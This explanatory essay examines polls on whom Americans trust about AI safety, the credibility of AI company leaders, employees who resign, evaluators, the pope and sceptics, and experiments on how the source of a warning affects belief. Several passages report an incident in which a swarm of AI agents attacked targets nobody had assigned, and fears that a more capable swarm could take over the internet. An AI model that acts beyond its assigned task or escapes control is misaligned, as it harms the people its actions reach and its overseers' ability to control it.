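A teacher could answer each question differently. She might take advice from a university researcher, want a federal agency to write the rules, admire the pope, and plan her lessons with a chatbot from a company she distrusts.

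### Guidance on AI safety

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, sponsored a survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's report, lists the sources that people trusted most for guidance on AI safety:

1. AI researchers at universities
2. international bodies
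3. AI researchers at non-profit organizations
4. independent technology journalists

One in five people trusted nobody on AI. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI, 31% among Republican women and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Some of those most worried about AI would be hard for any adviser to reach.

Knowledge had no simple relationship with trust. Of the people who said they knew nothing about AI, 31% trusted nobody, as did 26% of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do. People with the lowest quiz scores trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers.

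The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% of respondents named AI researchers or international bodies, and calls the public's preference for independent oversight "a clear mandate". The institute sponsored the survey and has an interest in that result, and some of the non-profit researchers in third place are its allies. But surveys with other sponsors also find that people trust experts much more than companies.

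### Who should manage AI

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, asked 51,993 Americans in late 2025 whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports an October 2026 survey in which people picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI.

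| | Guidance on AI safety (Bryson Gillette) | Decisions about AI (Anthropic) | Regulating AI (Navigator Research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers or independent experts | 1st and 3rd | 43% | 48% |
| International bodies | 2nd | 20% | 21% |
| Federal government | Not in the top four | 20% | 33% (a new AI agency) |
| AI companies | Not in the top four | 15% | 21% |

International bodies came second as a source of guidance, but people trusted them no more than they trusted the companies to regulate AI. People may want advice from international scientists without wanting them to govern the United States. Navigator Research's wording may also matter, because it gave an organization run by the United Nations as its example of an international body.

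The order also changed within the Future of Life Institute's survey, where differences between pollsters cannot explain the change. On the question of who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first and national regulators a close second. Technology companies came fourth overall but first among people with low quiz scores.

Experts do well in polls about trust partly because of how pollsters describe them. Navigator Research asked about "independent experts outside the government and artificial intelligence industry", which implies that they have no obvious stake. Real experts have employers and funders, and an opponent will mention those ties.

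Anthropic's figure of 15% for companies is more believable because it is unflattering to Anthropic. But the company has a use for it, since it cites the survey alongside its own proposals for mandatory safety testing.

### AI scientists compared with other scientists

Experts get less favourable ratings when the question does not describe them as independent. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared American opinion of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People rated each group on 13 items, which the researchers sorted into five dimensions. The table gives average scores for seven of these items, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is more favourable.

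| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility: competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Credibility: trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Credibility: share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence: avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Unbiasedness: unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit: benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
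| Self-correction: catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

AI scientists scored 0.26 points below scientists in general on competence, but 0.59 below on trustworthiness and 0.52 below on shared values. Under the trust, confidence and cooperation model, they lack social trust more than confidence, so showing more technical skill would probably do little to increase trust in them.

These scores are consistent with the Future of Life Institute's ranking. University researchers can rank first even if people distrust most of the groups listed, and an average of 2.97 for trustworthiness is just below the middle of the scale. Respondents may also have pictured different people, since "AI scientists" could include employees of the companies.

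The belief that AI science brings benefits predicted support for federal funding of AI research more strongly than credibility did, with standardized weights of 0.31 and 0.16 in the 2025 data. Perceived usefulness also strongly predicted support for biotechnology in Europe. Walter and colleagues collected their latest answers in February 2025, so their data don't measure how the incidents and warnings of 2026 affected AI scientists' reputation.

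### Companies and government

Later polls show that AI companies have a poor reputation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

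*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans. When asked about data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what was best for society, and 59% said the same of the national government. The 71% is well above Quinnipiac's 45%, but the difference does not show that distrust rose over a month, because data centres are a separate issue that has angered people who live near them.

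People also have definite views about AI companies' motives. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), large majorities thought the companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier. People who think a company wants to replace workers could distrust it even if its models had never caused an accident.

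Many people distrust government as well as companies on AI. In the same CBS News poll, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The British public took a similar view of GM food in 2003.

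The public might therefore support a new agency as a regulator without putting much trust in its warnings. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies.

Neither political party has much of an advantage. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, about 4 in 10 people trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Voters who had to choose between the parties in April preferred the Democrats by 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026).

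### Whether AI is becoming partisan

Liberals and conservatives disagreed much less about AI scientists in February 2025 than they had about climate scientists. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, down from 0.48 a year earlier. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Ideology explained 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists and 31% in ratings of climate scientists.

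Polls from 2026 show wider differences, though their questions are about AI itself and its regulation rather than about scientists. The next table includes figures from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and from a Pew survey of about 3,600 people in March, reported by Mahoning Matters.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
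|---|---|---|---|
| Government does too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin) | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| AI is bad for society (The Pulse of NH) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction from AI (The Pulse of NH) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
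| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Mahoning Matters) | 36% | 54% | −18 |

Most people in both parties still want more AI regulation, which is no longer true of climate policy. In the Navigator Research survey, independents were less likely to want more regulation (56%) than Republicans were, so the pattern isn't purely partisan. In late 2025, Anthropic found that most of its questions did not heavily divide Americans by party.

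AI could still become a partisan issue, even with party gaps of 13 to 25 points. In 2001 the partisan gap on whether humans were the main cause of global warming was only 20 points, and it has since tripled.

It is harder to say whether the gap on AI is growing, because the polls used different questions. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The gap on extinction in 2026 may reflect the change in question rather than a change in opinion, since someone can think a threat is possible without calling it a high risk. Asking the same question every few months would provide better evidence.

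Republican leaders also send mixed cues. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while his ally Steve Bannon and, on the left, Bernie Sanders have called for federal action. If more Republican politicians repeat Trump's view, Republican voters may follow them, as they seem to have done on other hazards.

Trust in the government to regulate AI probably depends on who is president. In March 2026, with a Republican in the White House, Republicans had more of this trust, although they were less likely to want regulation. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, the few groups in which most people were confident in federal regulation of AI included Trump's "MAGA" supporters (57%) and Republican men (55%). Among all voters, 63% lacked that confidence, little changed since 2023. The average could stay about the same even if Republicans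 and Democrats switched positions when a new president took office.

### Liking AI and using it

Opinions of AI itself depend heavily on the question. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% in September. An NBC News poll of registered voters that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March found 26% favourable and 46% unfavourable. The NBC poll may have made it easier to stay neutral, since 28% of its respondents expressed neither view, compared with 9% in Navigator's October poll. Although favourability rose between September and October, support for more regulation was also 6 points higher in October 2026 than in December 2025.

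Popular public figures do not necessarily have influence on a particular subject. In July 2025 Gallup found that 57% of Americans had a favourable opinion of Pope Leo XIV and 11% an unfavourable one, the best rating of 14 public figures. He has since written an encyclical about AI, but Gallup did not ask whether people would take his advice on AI, and those who admire him may still doubt his competence in it.

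Many people use AI products without trusting them much. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 76% of people trusted AI rarely or only sometimes, and 21% trusted it most or almost all of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools fewer say they can trust*. In the same poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 industries, after adjusting for how well people know them, and finds trust falling as use rises. People can reasonably use a tool they trust only sometimes if they check the answers that matter.

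The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in many countries about AI, has found that people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. A plausible explanation, based on the trust, confidence and cooperation model, is that users can judge a chatbot by the answers it has given them but judge a company largely by what they think it wants.

Trust in government on AI varies by country. A KPMG study that Axios described in 2023 found that confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, compared with 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. Some people in China may have been reluctant to criticize their government to a pollster, but that is less likely to explain the figure for India. A speaker's standing in American polls is therefore a poor guide to how audiences elsewhere would respond. The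 KPMG figures are also more than three years old.

### Why trust ratings do not measure persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved people's opinions even when a label identified it as AI, although few of them would have named a chatbot as their most trusted adviser. The polls alone therefore don't justify having university researchers deliver every warning about AI and machines deliver none.

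The most trusted speaker may also be popular mainly with people who already agree with him. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 want stricter rules for AI and 40 do not. Their trust in two possible speakers is as follows:

| | Trusted by supporters of stricter rules | Trusted by everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | 45 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 55 |
| Retired general | 12 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 32 |

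If half of the people who trust a speaker but do not yet agree with the warning are persuaded by it, the researcher persuades 5 people and the general persuades 10. A poll that reported only how many people trust each speaker would make the researcher look like the better choice.

How people judge a message also depends on what they expect the speaker to say. Only 24% of Americans have some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, but that rating probably reflects how people would react to reassurance. A warning from the same executives might be more credible because it seems to go against their interest, unless people suspect them of advertising how powerful their products are.

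Trust can also follow from agreement, as the associationist account holds. Someone who already fears AI may trust university researchers because she has heard some of them express the same fears. In that case, it would be wrong to conclude that they caused her fear.

Finally, polls about AI mostly rate categories of people, while real warnings come from individuals. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* notes that Americans generally think well of science but often cannot name a living scientist. Someone who approves of "AI researchers at universities" may have no particular person in mind. When a named professor appears on television, viewers learn who pays her, how she talks and perhaps how she votes, any of which could change their opinion of her. To find out how much her name adds to a warning, researchers have to give the same warning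 to two similar groups, with her name in one version and not in the other.

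## Who is warning about AI, and the reasons to believe or doubt them

Viewers who see a named professor warn about AI can ask what she knows, what she gains or loses by warning, and whether she shares their values. In 2026, Americans could ask the same about company heads, researchers who had resigned, a pope, and a president who called the danger a hoax.

### Company leaders

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm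 could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei is better placed than almost anyone to know what unreleased models can do. Outsiders can check part of his account, because METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings, but they cannot check how fast research inside Anthropic is speeding up. Inside knowledge helps less with his guess of 6 to 12 months, because it concerns something that has never happened. If people remember the guess as a prediction, it could damage his credibility by the autumn of 2027.

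People disagree more about what he gains or loses. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). Trump was mocking their business sense, but his question is also the best argument for believing them. If strict rules would hurt their companies, executives who ask for such rules are speaking against their own interest.

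One objection to AI companies' warnings is that they also serve as advertising, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, such warnings help companies raise money by reinforcing the idea that only a few of them can build AI safely, but they also scare consumers. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

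A related objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers Trump's question by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

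Bayes' rule shows how much depends on which reading is right. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and a 60% chance that executives would warn about the danger if it were.

| How often executives would warn if AI were not dangerous | Her belief after a warning |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 20% |

She might choose 10%, as the residents did for the solvent company, if she thinks warnings drive customers away, or 40% if she thinks they attract investors. At 40%, the same essay should barely change her mind. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, but their agreement should not add much, because if warnings benefit one AI company, they probably benefit its rivals too.

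Some evidence bears on which figure is more realistic. Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028, which suggests they see a downside to frightening people. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander shows that Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha adds that Amodei made the same arguments whether Anthropic was behind OpenAI, catching up or leading.

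This record makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares. But it also makes his latest warning less informative, because someone who has warned for 13 years would probably have warned in 2026 whatever his models did. His change of mind about slowing down is more useful to voters. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but that it makes sense now.

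### Delays, share prices and proposed rules

Executives can also show that they believe a warning by making sacrifices to act on it. In September, Sacks challenged companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" without government help (The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had done some of this.

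Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It planned to try waiting 14 days before using any model that advanced the frontier to help improve later ones. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

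The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following an offering that raised $81.3 billion (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or could check the new one, and that products already earning money came out on schedule. The shares rose about 7% that morning, but the essay may not have been the reason, because index funds had to buy them that day.

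The same post reports stronger evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already listed it as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed in October. This is better evidence than the essay because the disclosure might have put investors off buying, and a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. It doesn't show how much the delay cost, though. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic might have needed some of the time anyway to secure its computers.

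David Karpf, who has long criticized the public writings of technology executives, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. Karpf also thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar case from the right, arguing that only rich, established companies could afford to comply.

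The November proposals only partly fit this objection. They apply to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a challenger would face audits just as it caught up. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, which would often constrain the leader. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they follow the rules. A company seeking protection from regulation would have little reason to ask for either.

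A rule can protect established companies and also reduce a real danger. If Anthropic would profit from regulation, that is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, as Karpf recommends, but it is only weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Karpf doubts that anyone can read the September essay neutrally. Readers who see Amodei as the responsible AI executive will find it responsible, and those who see him as a huckster will find more evidence of that, as the associationist account would predict. Few audiences are likely to start on his side. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, observes that the American left has long distrusted big corporations and that the right came to distrust technology companies after years of disputes over censorship. Abroad, China's *Global Times* called the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry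 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Employees and people who resign

Researchers at AI companies know much of what their chief executives know and have less control over the advertising. In July 2026, staff at AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's September essay links to. Signing such a letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, because the signatories keep their salaries and shares. But anyone at Anthropic who signed in July took more risk than someone who waited until the chief executive had said much the same.

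Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, days before Amodei's essay, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks Coxon probably lost millions of dollars in shares by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. He now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI. People who leave can gain attention and sometimes a new career, but few would risk or give up that much money for a warning they did not believe.

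When a researcher gives up a job to warn about AI, the sacrifice is good evidence that the researcher is sincere, but weaker evidence that the warning is right. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and 1% of them would think catastrophe likely regardless of the evidence. If five of those 50 resign publicly each year, the public will hear five sincere warnings a year even if AI is safe. A sudden rise in resignations would be better evidence of danger than any single resignation.

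The reaction of colleagues who stay is also informative. Coxon said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance above 10% within ten years. Hubinger has a professional interest in people taking alignment seriously, but he could have said nothing, and he presumably also has an interest in his employer's good name.

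Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that that week's warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season (*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026)). Coordinated timing would not explain why Coxon gave up his shares. Companies also don't normally advertise themselves by having a former employee accuse them of gambling with people's lives.

### Scientists, evaluators and government institutes

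Alexander concludes that experts outside AI companies are "just as concerned" as those inside them. This suggests that company warnings are not only advertising, because the outside experts have nothing to sell. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority.

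His figures include none for company researchers, so the survey can't compare the two groups and supports only the weaker conclusion that many outside experts are concerned. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more likely to respond. Those who study how to train neural networks have no special training in forecasting how a society will handle them. Still, concern among a large group of people who own no shares in Anthropic is hard to explain as part of the company's marketing.

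The best-known AI scientists disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio began campaigning the same year. LeCun is not worried. Alexander gives Hinton's estimate of the chance of disaster as 10 to 50%, while The Blaze gives it as 10 to 20%. Figures this loose are judgements rather than measurements. Hardwig would advise laypeople to suspend judgement when the best experts disagree, but they can still take precautions, as a resident who is unsure about the tap water can buy bottled water.

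Independent evaluators could settle some disputes by testing models themselves, but better access makes them more dependent on the company that grants it. Amodei wants evaluators to have desks in AI companies and nearly the same access as employees. Karpf compares this with the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He writes that entry-level jobs at Anthropic pay around $400,000, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will therefore eventually apply for one. Bank supervisors also work inside banks, but they are there by law and the bank cannot remove them.

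Critics also question METR's independence, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative points out that Open Philanthropy has helped to fund METR, and that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason to want a second opinion on METR's judgements of Anthropic, but a weaker reason to doubt its report on the July attack, which concerned OpenAI. Even so, an evaluator friendly to Anthropic might be more inclined to find fault with Anthropic's main rival. Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a much more direct tie to Anthropic, which will pay it $1 billion over five years, according to the same article.

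The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more worried about AI than Amodei is, and he criticizes the arrangement for another reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the companies have let evaluators in but, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access they were promised. An honest evaluator without full access might still miss a problem.

Government testers, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute, have no shares to protect. But they rely on companies for early access to models and on ministers for their budgets, and ministers may want AI companies to invest in their country. An American agency that warned about AI under Trump would be contradicting its own president, which makes such a warning less likely but would also make it unusually informative. Few voters have heard of the evaluators or the institutes, so their findings may reach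 the public mostly through journalists or politicians, whom people will judge by their own standards.

### The pope and the superintelligence statement

Pope Leo XIV, by contrast, is widely known, but few people would consider him a technical expert on AI. In May 2026 he released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a major papal letter) about AI. It warns that AI can weaken human judgement, imitate affection for vulnerable people, deepen inequality and spread disinformation, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). Leo also writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable".

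Many of these claims are about how people should live. Hardwig's case for deferring to experts does not cover such claims, so Leo's lack of technical training matters less than it would for a forecast about rogue agents. People who share his values have reason to listen, and the theologian Dan Rober told Axios that the warnings about children and chatbots could appeal well beyond Catholics.

Pope Leo has no AI products to sell, but he presented his encyclical on a panel that included Christopher Olah, a billionaire co-founder of Anthropic. Critics said the Vatican was lending the company its approval (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026)). Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, said the partnership made him nervous. Andrea Ciucci of the Pontifical Academy for Life replied that people who create a technology are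 responsible for it, so the Church needs to talk to them.

The encyclical also says that programmers do not write AI systems line by line but build a scaffold on which they "grow", which is how Anthropic describes its own technology. Someone who hears this from both the pope and Anthropic may have heard it from only one source. But the encyclical also attacks the concentration of power in technology companies, which a technology company is very unlikely to have commissioned. The Church has its own interest in the subject, which gives it a chance to regain moral authority after its sexual abuse scandals. Some of Trump's supporters may discount what Leo says about AI because Trump has attacked him publicly.

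An October 2025 statement aimed at a wider audience called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates (Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

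Prince Harry and Bannon have no special knowledge of AI, and the statement leaves the question of safety to scientists. Their signatures are cues to people who trust them. Bannon's signature shows Trump supporters that they can worry about AI without joining the other side, and it is more surprising than Rice's because it goes against the White House's position. But a list this mixed could also repel people, for example a Republican who likes Bannon but notices Rice's name first.

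The number of signatures is weak evidence of danger because the signatures are not independent. The Future of Life Institute organized the statement, so everyone on the list was answering the same campaigners' request. A signature does not show that each signer investigated the danger separately.

### Campaigners called doomers

Critics use "doomer" for people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and often for anyone who wants to slow it down. These critics make several accusations that need different answers. Sacks questions the motives of those giving the warnings, describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Trump calls the danger itself a hoax. He says the people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about climate change, so he is asking supporters who distrust climate warnings to distrust AI warnings too.

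In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei also uses the word "doomerism", which he defines as believing that doom is inevitable or, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Eight months later he complained that his own company's warnings brought accusations of "doomerism". The Blaze reports that he has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, which is high enough for many people to call him a doomer. Whether one person calls another a doomer often depends more on how far apart their views are than on the evidence for either view.

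The donations and attention campaigners receive depend on people taking the danger seriously, so their warnings alone are weak evidence, like those from the campaign group at the solvent site. But campaigners also publish arguments, which readers can judge without trusting the people who make them.

In *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one participant objects to Amodei's claim that pessimists rely on a hidden assumption about how a powerful AI would behave, calling that supposed assumption "a carefully argued conclusion". Mowshowitz makes a similar charge against Amodei, writing that he asserts that companies can build AI safely without explaining why he believes it. Leo answers the accusation of hostility to progress by arguing in the encyclical that asking for caution does not mean opposing technology.

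These replies show that accusing pessimists of quasi-religious thinking is no substitute for finding the mistake in their argument, though they do not show that the pessimists are right. The accusation is fairer when made against campaigners who say that disaster is certain, because nobody has evidence that it is.

### People who think the warnings exaggerated

People who reassure the public also have interests. Jensen Huang, who has called the risks of AI overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies need. He knows the hardware as well as anyone, but a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales. Trump has no technical background and treats the AI boom as his own achievement, according to Basu. Share prices slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay because slower development could mean less demand for chips and data centres.

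LeCun has more relevant expertise than either of them. He runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which gives him a reason to play down the danger, but he was dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he founded it. Anyone who accepts Amodei's long record as evidence of sincerity should accept LeCun's too.

Some sceptics' claims are narrower than their slogans. In May 2025 Sacks said that losing control of superintelligence and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were exaggerating them beyond the evidence. This is an accusation of alarmism in the strict sense, which could be tested against evidence and is much easier to defend than the claim that the danger is a hoax.

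Bayes' rule applies to reassurance as well as to warnings. Suppose the voter who began with a 20% belief that AI is dangerous thinks a chip seller would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 85% of the time if it were dangerous. Hearing him call it safe should lower her belief in the danger only to about 18%. A safety researcher whose job depends on the danger might call AI safe 40% of the time if it were safe and 5% of the time if it were dangerous. Hearing the researcher call it safe should lower her belief from 20% to about 3%.

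## Experiments on AI warnings

Bayes' rule describes how much a voter should learn from a chip seller or a safety researcher. Researchers can test how much people actually learn by attributing the same message about AI to different sources. Few have done so, and the clearest example concerns electricity rather than catastrophe.

### Scientist or journalist

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 Americans that varied source and content independently. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text credited its facts either to scientists or to a news article, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from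 −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average from the control group's 8.5.

| Message | Credited to scientists | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from the negative message to the positive one raised ratings by about 50 points, while changing the source changed them by at most 2. The source had a statistically significant effect on only one outcome, whether people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With more than a dozen outcomes tested, that result could easily be due to chance.

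The contrast between sources was weak, though. The two versions of each text differed by only a few words, and readers could assume that the news article was reporting what scientists had found. Neither source had an obvious stake in AI, and a chip company and a campaign group might have produced a much larger gap. The contrast in content was much stronger, since the two messages reached opposite conclusions.

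Policy opinions changed less than beliefs. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5 points after the negative message and fell by 4 after the positive one, though the fall was not statistically significant.

### Six sources in China

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 that compared a wider range of sources. In it, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and had to keep it on screen for 40 seconds. The post came from an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science influencer, and described either a visible or an invisible risk. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after.

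Zhang has published the design and data but no results, so the experiment does not yet show which source people believed. It may also be too small to show this. Six sources and two kinds of risk make 12 groups of about 53 people. Combining the two kinds of risk gives about 106 people per source, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, slightly above the average source effect of 0.35 in Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis. To show that the source matters more for invisible risks than for visible ones, the gap between the two source effects would have to be about twice as large, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations.

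In other comparisons of speakers, the content also varies. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The voters may trust a pope more than an investor, or they may have agreed with the pope's statement regardless of who made it. Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has the same problem, because the AI experts in that survey read different arguments by different writers.

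### Company heads in focus groups

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested warnings from company heads with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests.

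The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about the risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

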